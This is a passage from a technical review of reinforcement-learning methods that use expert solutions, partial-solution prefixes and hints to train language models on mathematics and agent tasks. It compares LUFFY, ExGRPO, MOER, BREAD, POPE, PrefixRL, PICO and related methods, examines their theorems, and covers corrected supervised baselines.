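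Supervised training teaches the model to reproduce the expert's text by raising the logarithm of each expert token's probability, so its gradient is $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. LUFFY's formula, before a refinement described below, raises the probability itself, so its gradient is $\pi_\theta\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. LUFFY therefore also trains the model to imitate the expert, but weights each token by the probability the policy already gives it. Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *MOER*, describing the expert losses of LUFFY and its main rivals as softened supervised training.

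Yan and colleagues also drop clipping for the expert's tokens, which makes no difference. A verified solution never has a negative advantage, so only the upper clipping limit could affect it. Its tokens' weights never exceed 1, which is below that limit.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Yan and colleagues prove a convergence theorem and say that the constant denominator preserves it. The theorem assumes a smooth objective $J$, gradients no larger than $\sigma$, weights between $w_{\min}$ and $w_{\max}$, and a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt K$ for $K$ updates. It concludes that

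$$\min_{0\le k<K}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla J(\theta_k)\|^2\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\,(J^*-J_0)\,L\,w_{\max}}{K\,w_{\min}}}$$

where $J_0$ is the starting value of the objective, $J^*$ its best value, and $L$ a limit on how quickly the gradient changes. In words, at some point during training the gradient becomes small, and the longer the training, the smaller the bound.

The gradient of expected reward can be small even when the policy is bad. Trainers bring in an expert for problems the policy almost never solves, and on those problems the gradient is close to zero from the start. A policy that never improved on them would therefore satisfy the theorem.

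The assumption about the weights is also doubtful. With a denominator of 1, no weight exceeds 1, but the weights can be arbitrarily close to zero. If the smallest is 0.0001, the bound is 100 times looser than with equal weights, and offsetting that takes 10,000 times as many updates.

The proof also has a gap, because it takes the weight outside the average as if the weight were independent of the gradient it multiplies. For example, two samples with gradients of +3 and −1 have an average gradient of +1, but weights of 0.1 and 1 change the average to −0.35. The update then moves in the wrong direction even though both weights are within bounds. Even without this gap, the theorem covers only the unrefined loss, not the one LUFFY finally uses, so the case for the method has to rest on experiments.

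### Shaping the weights

Multiplying by the policy's own probability makes the gradient very small for low-probability tokens, which may be the steps the policy most needs to learn. The gradient on the expert token's logit is $\pi(1-\pi)$ times the advantage, where $\pi$ is the token's probability, and the gradient on every other logit at that position is no larger in magnitude. The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ is about 0.01 when $\pi$ is 0.01 and 0.25 when $\pi$ is 0.5, so training mostly reinforces tokens that already have a moderate probability.

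Yan and colleagues observed the result as a loss of entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy fell much faster with the expert solution in the group than in ordinary on-policy training. Validation scores rose quickly at first, then flattened and ended level with those of on-policy training.

Their remedy, which they call policy shaping, replaces $\pi$ in the loss with

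$$f(\pi)=\frac{\pi}{\pi+0.1},\qquad f'(\pi)=\frac{0.1}{(\pi+0.1)^2}$$

By the chain rule, the gradient on the logit is $f'(\pi)\,\pi(1-\pi)$. The table shows this gradient for an advantage of 1, with supervised training for comparison.

| Policy's probability of the expert's token | Supervised training | Without shaping | With shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.082 |
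| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.225 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.069 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.009 |

Shaping increases the gradient for tokens with a probability below about 0.22 and reduces it for the rest. The shaped gradient is largest at a probability of about 0.08. Shaping never increases a gradient more than tenfold, so a token with a probability of 0.001 still gets only about a hundredth of the gradient it would get in supervised training.

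With shaping, entropy stayed higher than in on-policy training, where it dropped almost to zero after about 200 steps. The policy still imitated R1 a good deal. On 1,000 held-out problems, Yan and colleagues measured the overlap between each model's answers and R1's with BLEU, a score based on shared word sequences. On-policy training scored 8.8, LUFFY 44.8 and supervised training 57.5.

### The original results

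The main experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, and six benchmarks: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC, MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench. LUFFY averaged 50.1, compared with 45.5 for on-policy reinforcement learning, 44.1 for supervised training on R1's solutions, and 48.2 for supervised training followed by reinforcement learning.

The expert solution alone did not produce the gain. Without shaping, the mixed group averaged 44.4, slightly below on-policy training. Shaping raised this to 47.8, and removing clipping from the policy's own tokens raised it to 50.1. Neither change helped on-policy training, which fell to 42.0 with shaping and 44.9 without clipping. Yan and colleagues report one figure for each setting. Their significance test resamples the test questions, so it doesn't measure how much the scores would vary between training runs.

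A test with Llama-3.1-8B, a general model trained on less mathematics, is more relevant to groups in which every attempt fails. On problems that R1 could solve within 4,000 tokens, the training reward collapsed to zero with on-policy learning but rose steadily when each group included an expert solution. This is good evidence that the added success restores the missing training signal. The Llama model tested on the six benchmarks was trained on easier problems, which R1 could solve within 2,000 tokens, and it remained weak, averaging 13.2.

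### The supervised baselines, corrected

The comparison with supervised training has not held up. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traced the weak supervised scores to two software errors.

The larger one was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. To save memory, a trainer can split each batch into pieces, add up their gradients, and keep the optimizer in the computer's main memory instead of on the graphics processor. From September 2024, DeepSpeed copied only the first piece's gradient to main memory in this setup. If a batch of 64 examples was split into eight pieces, 56 examples had no effect. Training didn't crash and the model still learned, but less well.

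The second error was in OpenRLHF, the program Yan and colleagues used for supervised training. It averaged the loss within each piece, then averaged those averages. If one piece has 1,000 tokens and another has 4,000, a token in the short piece counts four times as much as one in the long piece.

LUFFY ran in verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the optimizer error lowered only the baseline scores LUFFY was compared against. Limozin and colleagues trained on the same data and tested on the same six benchmarks. The supervised figures in their column are means and standard deviations over three runs with different random seeds.

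| Training | Yan and colleagues | Limozin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 44.1 | 52.2 ± 0.2 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 57.0 ± 0.3 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 46.3 (one run) |
| On-policy reinforcement learning only | 45.5 | – |

Supervised training alone now scores above every LUFFY figure, not only the low 46.3 from a rerun that used a single seed and a newer version of the software.

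The two errors don't explain the whole difference. Limozin and colleagues measured the errors' effects separately on another set of tests, which leaves out Minerva and adds MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. With both errors, supervised training averaged 48.3. Fixing only the loss gave 49.1, fixing only the optimizer gave 53.4, and fixing both gave 54.0, close to the 53.8 from a separate implementation in verl. But Yan and colleagues' published supervised scores average 44.4 on the same tests. The errors therefore account for 5.7 of the 9.6 points, and something else in the original set-up must account for the rest.

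The reanalysis casts less doubt on the comparison with on-policy training, because Yan and colleagues ran both methods in verl. The reanalysis includes no new run of on-policy training alone, so it neither confirms nor refutes LUFFY's 4.6-point lead. The size of that lead now looks less certain, since Zhong and colleagues got 48.4 when they reran LUFFY on the same six benchmarks.

Limozin and colleagues think the order of the stages explains the advantage. After supervised training, the Qwen model began reinforcement learning with a training reward above 80%, a level LUFFY never reached, so groups in which every attempt fails should be rare from the first step. Part of that 80% may be recall, because the model had already seen each solution three times, but its scores on new problems rose too. The Llama model began reinforcement learning at about 60%, while LUFFY on Llama stayed below 30%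 for all 500 steps. Over five benchmarks (AIME 2025 is missing), the Llama model averaged 43.7 after both stages, 33.9 after supervised training alone and 14.4 with LUFFY.

The gradient table may explain why Llama suffers most, though nobody has tested this directly. A model that is weak at mathematics presumably assigns very low probability to many of R1's tokens, and LUFFY's loss gives such tokens only a small fraction of the gradient that supervised training would. The supervised stage also used a learning rate 50 times as high.

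Yan and colleagues had argued that LUFFY generalizes better outside mathematics. On three tests of science and general knowledge, they reported scores of 57.8 for LUFFY and 44.8 for supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. The corrected score for this two-stage method is 59.9. Supervised training alone scores only 52.4, so the reinforcement learning stage matters more on these tests than on mathematics.

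The two-stage method uses less compute than LUFFY only when its reinforcement learning stage is short. Limozin and colleagues estimate $3.6\times10^{19}$ arithmetic operations for a version with 50 steps of reinforcement learning, against $6.7\times10^{19}$ for LUFFY. The 50-step version averaged 55.6 on the six mathematics benchmarks. The version that averaged 57.0 took 500 steps and, by their formula, roughly twice as much compute as LUFFY.

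Their experiments cover mathematics and two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They leave open whether an expert solution in the group might still help a model that has first had proper supervised training.

### Replaying the policy's own successes

Zhan and colleagues' ExGRPO uses the policy's own stored successes instead of expert solutions. It groups one stored success with seven fresh attempts, and these groups make up half of each batch. Problems that the policy solves about half the time are sampled most often, and problems that it solves every time are removed from the store. If a problem has several stored solutions, ExGRPO picks the one with the lowest entropy under the current policy. Zhan and colleagues chose this rule because some successes are lucky. They traced invalid code blocks in the policy's mathematics answers to high-entropy solutions in the store.

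ExGRPO borrows LUFFY's shaping function, which in LUFFY favours tokens that are unlikely under the policy. In ExGRPO, the function's input is the importance ratio against the past policy, so it favours tokens that have become much less likely than they were under that past policy. The ratio is 1 for any token whose probability hasn't changed, and at that value shaping cuts the gradient to about a twelfth of its usual size. Shaping strengthens the gradient only for tokens whose probability has dropped below about 22% of its former value.

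Replay cannot help with a problem that the policy has never solved, because the store holds no solution to it. Late in training, the policy had solved about half the problems at least once. Replay can still help with a problem that the policy solved once and now fails, and on Llama-3.1-8B it kept training stable where on-policy learning collapsed.

On the same six mathematics benchmarks, ExGRPO averaged 48.3 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, against 45.3 for on-policy training. Sampling problems from either a wider or a narrower range of difficulty reduced the average to 46.2, so either the method needs careful tuning or its scores vary by a couple of points from run to run. Zhan and colleagues also used ExGRPO to continue training a finished LUFFY model, which raised its average from 50.1 to 51.4, while further on-policy training lowered it to 48.7.

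### Expert text with the ordinary ratio

Han, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Can David Beat Goliath?*, treat the expert's tokens as if the policy had written them. They divide each token's current probability by its probability under the policy just before the update, and set any further correction for the expert to 1. They chose this deliberately, whereas a forced "Wait" can get credit through the same ratio by accident.

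At the first update the ratio is 1 for every expert token, even very unlikely ones. A token with probability 0.01 therefore gets the full supervised gradient, 0.99 times the advantage, compared with 0.082 times in LUFFY. But with a clipping limit of 0.2, the token gets no further gradient from that batch once its probability has risen by 20%. LUFFY's gradient is much weaker for unlikely tokens, but clipping never cuts it off.

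Han and colleagues train small search agents on four consumer graphics cards, with 144 rollouts per step. With this little compute, most attempts find none of the documents they need, and the agents learn to answer from memory without searching. To prevent this, the researchers use only four questions for the first 50 steps and add one expert search to the agent's own attempts at each question. The remaining 215 steps use no expert text. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter agent matched the reference answer exactly on 22.6% of questions, averaged over six question sets, compared with 11.9% for the best competing method given the same compute. It made about three searches per question, while agents trained with the competing methods made about one or none.

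Han and colleagues use only four examples, but these don't account for all of the improvement. They also reward the agent for finding relevant documents and let it resume its most promising partial searches. They report that seeding beats supervised training on the same four searches, which is a much weaker baseline than supervised training on 45,000 solutions.

Expert text can also differ too much from the model's own for the model to learn from it directly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Off-Policy to On-Policy*, train a model that operates a desktop computer from screenshots. Their expert, Agent S2, splits its work among a planner and other components, and it can take some actions that the model being trained cannot. They report that mixing expert records into training, even after converting their format, could leave the model worse than training it with plain GRPO.

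Their method, BEPA, therefore has the model redo the expert's work. GPT-4o condenses each expert record into a plan, and the untrained model attempts the task with the plan in its prompt. It succeeded on 88 of 115 tasks. During training, BEPA adds a stored success to a group of eight attempts only when all eight fail, and whenever the model solves the task alone, BEPA replaces the stored success with the new solution. Like Han and colleagues, Wang and colleagues use the ordinary old-policy ratio. Success on the benchmark OSWorld-Verified rose from 22.87% before training to 32.13%, and on held-out tasks from 5.74% to 10.30%.

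### An expert opening with the full solution in reserve

In MOER, Zhong and colleagues give the policy the opening of the expert's reasoning and have it finish the solution. If the answer is correct, the opening and the policy's completion enter the group together. If the answer is wrong, the program discards the completion and uses the expert's full solution instead, which they call selective rollback. The opening covers all of the expert's reasoning for the first 50 training steps, then shrinks towards a tenth of it.

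The derivation for insertions doesn't carry over, even though the policy's completion is on-policy given the opening, because rollback replaces failed completions with the expert's solution. If the policy finishes correctly one time in four, that place in the group holds the policy's own completion a quarter of the time and the expert's solution otherwise. Its reward is always 1, so the loss never penalizes a failed completion. Zhong and colleagues recognize this selection bias and apply a softened supervised loss to the whole rollout, including the tokens the policy sampled.

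In their experiments this choice hardly mattered. Treating the completions as ordinary on-policy text gave an average of 48.9 on the six benchmarks, against 49.1 for the full method. Removing rollback lowered the average to 46.2 and made training collapse. Putting the full expert solution in every group, with the same loss, gave 48.6, so the shrinking opening added half a point.

Zhong and colleagues also found that attempts continuing from the opening of an expert solution succeeded more often than unaided ones, and that the gap closed during training. They take this as a sign that the policy learned what the opening had supplied. But the opening was also getting shorter over that period, which alone would have narrowed the gap.

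Yan and colleagues gained 2.3 points with LUFFY by removing the clipping from the policy's own tokens, but reruns by Zhong and colleagues cast doubt on that gain. When they took four update steps from each batch of rollouts instead of two, LUFFY collapsed midway through training, which they attribute to the missing clipping. MOER, which keeps the clipping, stayed stable.

MOER scores 49.1, which is 0.7 points higher than Zhong and colleagues' rerun of LUFFY. They do not cite the reanalysis, and their supervised baselines match Yan and colleagues' uncorrected scores on every benchmark. Before any reinforcement learning, the corrected supervised model scores 3.1 points higher than MOER on the same six benchmarks.

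## Does practice from partial solutions help when no partial solution is given?

MOER trains the policy both to imitate an expert's opening and to continue from it. A simpler design masks the opening and trains only on the continuation. The simpler design is worth using only if practice at finishing solutions also makes the policy better at starting them.

### Why a head start brings back the signal

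In *BREAD*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain the benefit with a simple probability calculation. If a solution has $T$ steps and the model completes each one independently with probability $\epsilon$, the model earns a reward with probability $\epsilon^T$. If it starts $\tau$ steps from the end, the probability is $\epsilon^\tau$. With ten steps and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the model succeeds about once in a thousand attempts from the beginning, but once in eight from three steps before the end.

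The steps of a real problem are rarely equally hard, and one key idea often accounts for most of the difficulty. In an invented four-step problem, the policy finds the right substitution with probability 0.02, rewrites the equation correctly with probability 0.5, solves it with probability 0.8 and picks the valid root with probability 0.9. The table follows from these four probabilities.

| Steps in the prefix | Chance of a correct finish | Groups of eight with both successes and failures |
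|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| 1 | 36% | 97.2% |
| 1 and 2 | 72% | 92.8% |
| 1 to 3 | 90% | 57.0% |
| All four | 100% | 0% |

A prefix can also be too long, since a group that always succeeds gives no signal either.

The example also shows how training could raise the edited return without helping the unedited return much. Suppose the policy trains only with the substitution already in place. At best it learns to finish every time, and the edited return rises from 0.36 to 1. If its chance of finding the substitution doesn't change, the unedited return can rise only from 0.007 to 0.02.

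That small rise can still matter if the bare problem is also in the training set. The share of bare groups with at least one success goes from 5.6% to 14.9%, and each success gives credit to the tokens of the substitution. But if the policy finds the substitution only once in 100,000 attempts, it solves the bare problem only once in 100,000 attempts, even if it always finishes correctly from there. The outcome then depends on whether practice at the later steps changes how often the policy finds the substitution.

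### Choosing where to start

BREAD, a method from Zhang and colleagues, first samples eight ordinary attempts and trains on them if any succeeds. If all eight fail, it divides an expert solution into ten parts and uses binary search to find how much of it to give the policy. It starts with half, then gives more if all eight continuations fail or less if all eight succeed, and stops at the first group with mixed results. The loss covers only the continuations.

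The BREAD paper tests its method on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, using two collections of math problems, MATH and NuminaMath-CoT. On NuminaMath-CoT, the larger model reached 64.7% with BREAD, against 53.7% with supervised training on all the expert solutions followed by GRPO. The smaller model barely beat its best supervised baseline (36.1% against 35.6%), and on MATH the larger model only matched its baseline. The most relevant test used 500 problems that a supervised model had failed three times each. After training on 400 of them, BREAD improved on the other 100, while the other methods' results barely changed.

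BREAD trains on ordinary attempts whenever one succeeds, so these gains come from practice both with and without hints. Zhang and colleagues also report that a model trained with 40% of each solution as a hint did better than the untrained model when both were tested on 200 questions without hints. But ordinary reinforcement learning would probably beat the untrained model too.

Prefix-RFT, by Huang and colleagues, includes the prefix in the loss. The policy continues from an expert's opening, and a supervised term also trains it to reproduce that opening, so the substitution in the invented problem would be trained directly. All problems use the same prefix fraction, which shrinks on a fixed schedule. Reruns by other researchers gave mixed results. In Beliaev's rerun it beat plain GRPO by 6.7 points, but he describes his version only by its schedule, so it may have left out the supervised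 term. In *When All Rollouts Fail*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that it scored 2.4 points below GRPO with a 4-billion-parameter model and about the same as GRPO with an 8-billion-parameter model.

Beliaev's own method adjusts the prefix length to keep the success rate near 50%, where the training signal is strongest. Every ten updates, his program draws a straight line through the last two measurements of the success rate to estimate the prefix length that would reach this target. For example, if shortening the prefix from 60% to 56% of the solution lowered the success rate from 66% to 58%, the estimate is 52%. Problems that looked harder before training get a prefix up to 15 percentage points longer than this common length, and easier ones get a shorter prefix. Over the last fifth of training, the program shortens every prefix to zero.

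Beliaev trained on about 6,800 hard problems from the DeepMath collection and tested on 1,000 others without prefixes. With the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the method scored 48.2%. A fixed set of prefix lengths for each problem scored 36.2%, and plain GRPO scored 30.1% with the same amount of computation. Targets from 37.5% to 62.5% gave scores between 46.5% and 48.2%, so the exact target mattered little. Leaving out the final shrinking lowered the score to 44.8%, so most of the gain came before the policy practised without prefixes at the end. Even in that run, the controller shortened prefixes as the policy improved and removed them from easy problems. He is a single independent researcher and has not released his training code or data, which is a reason to wait for a replication before relying on a gap of this size.

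Difficulty varies more between tasks when the tasks involve many actions. *Agent-G2* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. A prefix here is the series of actions that begins an expert's run. The program carries out these actions and the policy continues from there, for example after the right mug has been picked up.

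During one training run, Wang, Miao and colleagues measured which prefix lengths gave a success rate between 40% and 60%. Three fixed schedules, which give every task the same length, hit that range for only 15% to 23% of groups. Binary search with two attempts at each candidate length missed it for 75% of tasks, because two attempts are too few to estimate a success rate well. BREAD makes eight attempts at each length and accepts any mixed result, so it needs less precision. The useful lengths formed a fairly wide band around the best one, so Agent-G2 draws a length for each task from a bell curve instead of searching for an exact one. The curve is centred on longer prefixes for groups of tasks that the policy often fails, and it is wider when success varies more within a group.

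On ALFWorld, the random draw beat a single shared length adjusted towards a target success rate by 1.5 points (95.3% against 93.8%), so most of the improvement over GRPO comes from having well-chosen prefixes, and the random draw adds a little. Like Prefix-RFT, Agent-G2 also trains on the expert's actions in the prefix. Imitation alone works well on WebShop, where supervised training completed 69.5% of purchases correctly and GRPO completed 56.8%. Agent-G2's result there therefore can't be credited only to practice from partial solutions.

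| Method | Model | Test | Plain GRPO | With partial solutions in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BREAD | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | NuminaMath-CoT | 34.7 | 36.1 |
| BREAD | Qwen2.5, 3B | NuminaMath-CoT | 47.5 | 64.7 |
| Prefix-RFT, rerun by Beliaev | Qwen3, 1.7B | DeepMath, held out | 30.1 | 36.8 |
| Prefix-RFT, rerun by Wang, Chen and colleagues | Qwen3, 4B | Average of six tests | 27.9 | 25.5 |
| Steered prefix length | Qwen3, 0.6B | DeepMath, held out | 19.6 | 41.8 |
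| Steered prefix length | Qwen3, 1.7B | DeepMath, held out | 30.1 | 48.2 |
| Steered prefix length | Qwen3, 4B | DeepMath, held out | 54.9 | 64.1 |
| Agent-G2 | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | ALFWorld | 72.8 | 95.3 |
| Agent-G2 | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | WebShop purchases | 56.8 | 78.9 |

### How the skill could reach the bare problem

*POPE* (privileged on-policy exploration) gives an explanation that matches the invented example. Guided practice teaches the policy to succeed from certain intermediate states. An unaided attempt then only has to reach one of those states, and once some attempts do, ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens the steps that led there. POPE therefore trains on equal numbers of problems with and without guidance. The guidance is the shortest opening of a human solution from which the model succeeded at least once before this training.

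Long reasoning should make these states easier to reach. While continuing from a partial solution, a model often goes back, restates the problem and checks earlier steps. *POPE* argues that this takes the model through states much like those it would visit without the partial solution.

The paper tests this by changing the instruction so that the model must continue without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning anything in the partial solution. A model trained this way solved more of the hard problems with guidance and fewer without it. Training can therefore raise the edited return while lowering the unedited one, and here changing a few sentences in the prompt was enough to cause this.

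The result fits the overlap account, but another explanation is possible. A model that restates the partial solution samples those words itself, so they count in the loss, and training makes them more likely when the answer is correct. The model would then learn the early steps directly, in its own words. The altered instruction prevents both the overlap and the restating, so the test can't separate the two explanations.

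The experiments used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and problems that it had failed in all of 128 attempts. Tested without guidance, the model trained with POPE solved 15.5% of these problems per attempt, compared with 13.6% for the model trained by reinforcement learning on the problems alone. It solved 42.5% at least once in sixteen attempts, compared with 32.9%. These were the training problems, so the figures measure how much each model learned from them. On the 2025 problems of HMMT, a mathematics competition, the POPE model scored 37.8% and the other model 31.0%.

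Guidance helped far more when training included 1,000 easy problems alongside 256 hard ones. The success rate per attempt on the hard problems fell to 2.2% without guidance but stayed at 14.0% with it. *POPE* attributes the fall to ray interference, the tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving on problems that already earn rewards while progress on the others stalls.

#### What the theorems assume

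Setlur and colleagues call their version PrefixRL. Its objective is the sum of the returns on problems with and without prefixes. They prove that any policy that maximizes this sum also gets the maximum return on the problems without prefixes. The proof assumes that some policy the model could represent reproduces every stored correct solution with certainty. That policy gets the maximum return on both parts of the sum, so any policy that maximizes the sum must do the same.

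This is true, but only because the objective already includes the bare problems. If it didn't, a policy in the invented example that always finishes from the prefix would count as optimal even if it found the substitution only 2% of the time. The theorem also applies only to an optimal policy, not to one that is still learning.

Their second theorem covers learning speed. After $T$ updates with $N$ completions each, the average of the policies reached along the way, $\bar\pi_T$, satisfies with probability at least $1-\delta$

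$$\max_\pi J(\pi)-J(\bar\pi_T)\le O\left(\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_0)}{T}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(T|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{N}}\right)$$

Here $J$ is the return on bare problems and $\mu$ is the policy that reproduces the stored solutions. The KL term measures how improbable those solutions are under the starting model $\pi_0$, and $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of candidate functions for predicting future reward. If the solutions came from sampling the starting model up to $R$ times per problem, the KL term grows only with the logarithm of $R$, so even very rare successes can serve as starting material.

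The bound applies to the bare problems because the algorithm in the proof samples its starting points evenly from every position in the stored solutions, including the beginning. Half the time, it also makes the policy try the stored solution's next token. A learner trained this way practises the substitution as well as the steps after it.

In the experiments, Setlur and colleagues instead cut each solution at three fixed places between 40% and 80% of its length. Although they call the difference minor, it seems important for transfer because the policy then practises the first 40% of a solution only when it attempts the problem without a partial solution.

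Zhang and colleagues' theorem also depends on moving the start all the way back. Their student moves one step left or right at random along a number line and earns a reward only if it reaches a distant goal in time. The expert jumps several places at once, so the student cannot copy it. The student first starts from the expert's last position before the goal and memorizes the first successful path. The start then moves back one expert position at a time until it reaches zero, and the student joins the paths together.

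Suppose the goal is 1,000 places away, the expert jumps two places at a time, and each attempt can last up to 10,000 steps. The bounds imply that making 12 attempts from each of 500 starting points succeeds with probability above 99%, while 70 billion attempts from zero would almost certainly all fail. The proof uses a memory of paths in place of a neural network, and BREAD itself goes back only as far as it must to find a mixed group, rather than visiting every starting point in order.

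#### Training only with prefixes

Setlur and colleagues then left the bare problems out of training and tested the policy at every prefix length, including zero. Performance improved first near the lengths used in training, then at shorter ones, and eventually on the bare problems. They call this back-generalization, and neither theorem predicts it. When training used only very long prefixes, the improvement spread more slowly, but there was a measurable gain after 800 updates.

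The mask keeps the prefix tokens out of the loss, so the early steps can have improved only through weights that the model uses at every point in a solution. To explore how this happens, Setlur and colleagues searched the answers to two hard problems for words that indicate a strategy. On one problem, over half the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first so did about 90% of the continuations. After training, fewer continuations mentioned it and more mentioned a different theorem, which had appeared in under 2% of answers. The same changes appeared when the model was given the problem without a prefix, even though the loss had never covered the opening words of a solution. The policy therefore did more than copy its prefixes, but keyword counts on two problems are weak evidence for a general mechanism.

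Another experiment put a different problem and its full solution in the context. When the two problems called for the same strategy, training on one raised its success rate (at least one correct answer in four attempts) to 63%. It also raised the success rate on the other, which the model had seen only as context, to 60%. Training on the first problem without the second in its context brought it to only 18%. Unrelated pairs showed no benefit. The experiment involved only three problems.

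The larger main experiments used 1,000 problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had failed to solve in 512 attempts, and combined 3,000 prefixed versions with the 1,000 bare ones. On the bare training problems, PrefixRL finished about 45 percentage points above supervised training followed by reinforcement learning, and it needed half the computation to reach the same reward. It was also 12 points ahead on AIME 2025, a competition outside the training set. Prefixes written by a Qwen model worked about as well as the Llama model's own.

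The supervised model was at a disadvantage because it was trained on only one solution for each of 1,000 problems, whereas Limozin and colleagues used about 45,000. Setlur and colleagues say that a larger set would reduce the loss of variety they saw after supervised training. The 45-point lead therefore applies to a small set of hard problems with few solutions.

### Can the policy reach the states it practised?

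Wang, Chen and colleagues argue that even when the current policy writes a continuation, the continuation can start from a state the policy could never reach on its own. The policy then learns to work from the expert's intermediate result and may be unable to produce the whole argument without it. The invented problem with a one-in-100,000 substitution is an extreme case.

Their alternative, PICO, gives the expert's solution to a teacher model and only the problem to the student, then uses both models to choose each token. The program takes the teacher's top-ranked tokens and keeps those that also rank near the top for the student. It samples one of them using the student's probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. If the permitted tokens hold too little of the student's probability, the program allows more of the teacher's choices. If the total is still too low at a set limit, it samples from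 the student's probabilities without this restriction.

Suppose the student gives "Expand" probability 0.50, "Substitute" 0.30 and "Factor" 0.15. The teacher ranks "Substitute" first and "Factor" second, and the permitted tokens must together have at least 0.40 of the student's probability. "Substitute" alone has too little, so the program permits both, which together have 0.45. The student now writes "Substitute" with probability 0.30/0.45, or 0.67, and "Factor" with probability 0.33. The importance ratio for either token starts at 0.45, because the joint process was more likely to write it than the student alone.

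PICO uses this procedure only when every attempt in a group has failed. It generates one joint solution and, if the answer is correct, replaces a failed attempt with it. Wang, Chen and colleagues report that this gave up to 80% of such groups a correct solution. The loss includes every token of the joint solution and treats it as a response to the problem alone. This is the clearest advantage over a masked prefix, since the substituted text itself gets credit.

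Joint decoding doesn't remove the reachability problem entirely. With a minimum share of 0.40, it can multiply a token's probability by at most 2.5. If the substitution takes five unlikely tokens, each with probability 0.1, the student alone writes it once in 100,000 attempts. Joint decoding can raise that to about once in 1,000. A token that isn't on the student's list can't be chosen while the joint rule applies.

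A solution can also stay close to what the student would write at each token and still be very unlikely as a whole. If the permitted tokens hold 95% of the student's probability on average, the student's chance of staying within them for 1,000 tokens is roughly $5\times10^{-23}$. As in ExGRPO, the token-by-token importance ratio doesn't correct for this. So the joint solution, too, can pass through states the student would almost never reach alone.

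PICO scored higher than the methods it was compared with. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, it averaged 32.0% on six tests of mathematics and science, compared with 27.9% for GRPO, 29.8% for LUFFY and 25.5% for Prefix-RFT. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the averages were 35.4% for PICO, 31.8% for GRPO, 33.6% for LUFFY and 31.5% for Prefix-RFT. On the four mathematics tests, letting the teacher write the whole solution reduced the smaller model's average from 37.2% to 33.8%, so the student's part in choosing tokens seems to matter.

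Some of the gain may come from the teacher. In the mathematics experiments, the teacher was an instruction-trained model and the student was an untuned base model, so the teacher's rankings could pass on skills that weren't in the expert solution. This is less of a concern in the agent experiments, where teacher and student started as the same model. In those experiments, PICO averaged 74.3% over ALFWorld and a similar set of science tasks, compared with 67.5% for GRPO and 69.1% for Prefix-RFT.

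These scores don't show that unreachable states limited the other methods. Prefix-RFT both trains on expert text and continues from it, and either could explain its weak results. *POPE* provides better evidence for the objection, because its altered instruction improved performance with guidance but harmed performance without it. The slow transfer from very long prefixes in the PrefixRL experiments also supports the objection.

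Setlur and colleagues, however, saw gains on bare problems that the policy had never practised, so dependence on the prefix is not inevitable. Beliaev's final policy solved, on a single unaided try, about 17% of the problems that the model had failed in all of sixteen attempts before training. Wang, Chen and colleagues did not compare PICO with BREAD, POPE, PrefixRL or the steered prefix length, all of which leave the expert's text out of the loss. We therefore don't know whether joint decoding transfers better than a well-chosen masked prefix, and finding out would require running these methods on the same model with the same expert solutions.

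## When a hint is used in training, should the update include it in the prompt?

BREAD, POPE and PrefixRL keep the partial solution in the context when they update the policy. If the help is a hint in the prompt, the trainer can also remove it before the update, because the policy generated the whole answer. For an answer $y$ sampled from the policy given a problem $x$ and a hint $h$, the update can change $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,h)$, with the hint, or $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, without it.

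Keeping the hint in the prompt makes the learning on-policy, and the gradient is exact for the return on hinted prompts, by the derivation for insertions. But it directly trains only how the model answers when it has a hint. Removing the hint trains the model on the kind of prompt it will see when deployed, but makes the learning off-policy, since the policy would have written a different mix of answers without the hint.

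*Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much maximizing return with the hint can differ from maximizing return without it. A policy chooses between a shortcut, which always succeeds with the hint and never without it, and a robust method, which succeeds, say, 40% of the time either way. If it takes the shortcut with probability $\theta$, the hinted return is $\theta+0.4(1-\theta)$ and the unhinted return is $0.4(1-\theta)$. The hinted return is highest at $\theta=1$, where the unhinted return is zero.

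The example assumes that $\theta$ is the same with and without the hint. But a language model's behavior depends on its prompt, so it could learn to take the shortcut only when a hint is present, and its unhinted return might then hardly change. Experiments are needed to measure how often hinted training improves, worsens or does not affect unhinted performance.

### Keeping the hint in the update

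*Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps the hint in the prompt for the update. In its method, SAGE, the model first attempts each problem without help, usually eight times. If every attempt fails, the current policy reads the reference solution, writes a short plan from it, and attempts the problem again with the plan in the prompt. If those attempts also fail, the hints become more detailed, up to a third level. The update uses the prompt that produced the final group of attempts, including any hint.

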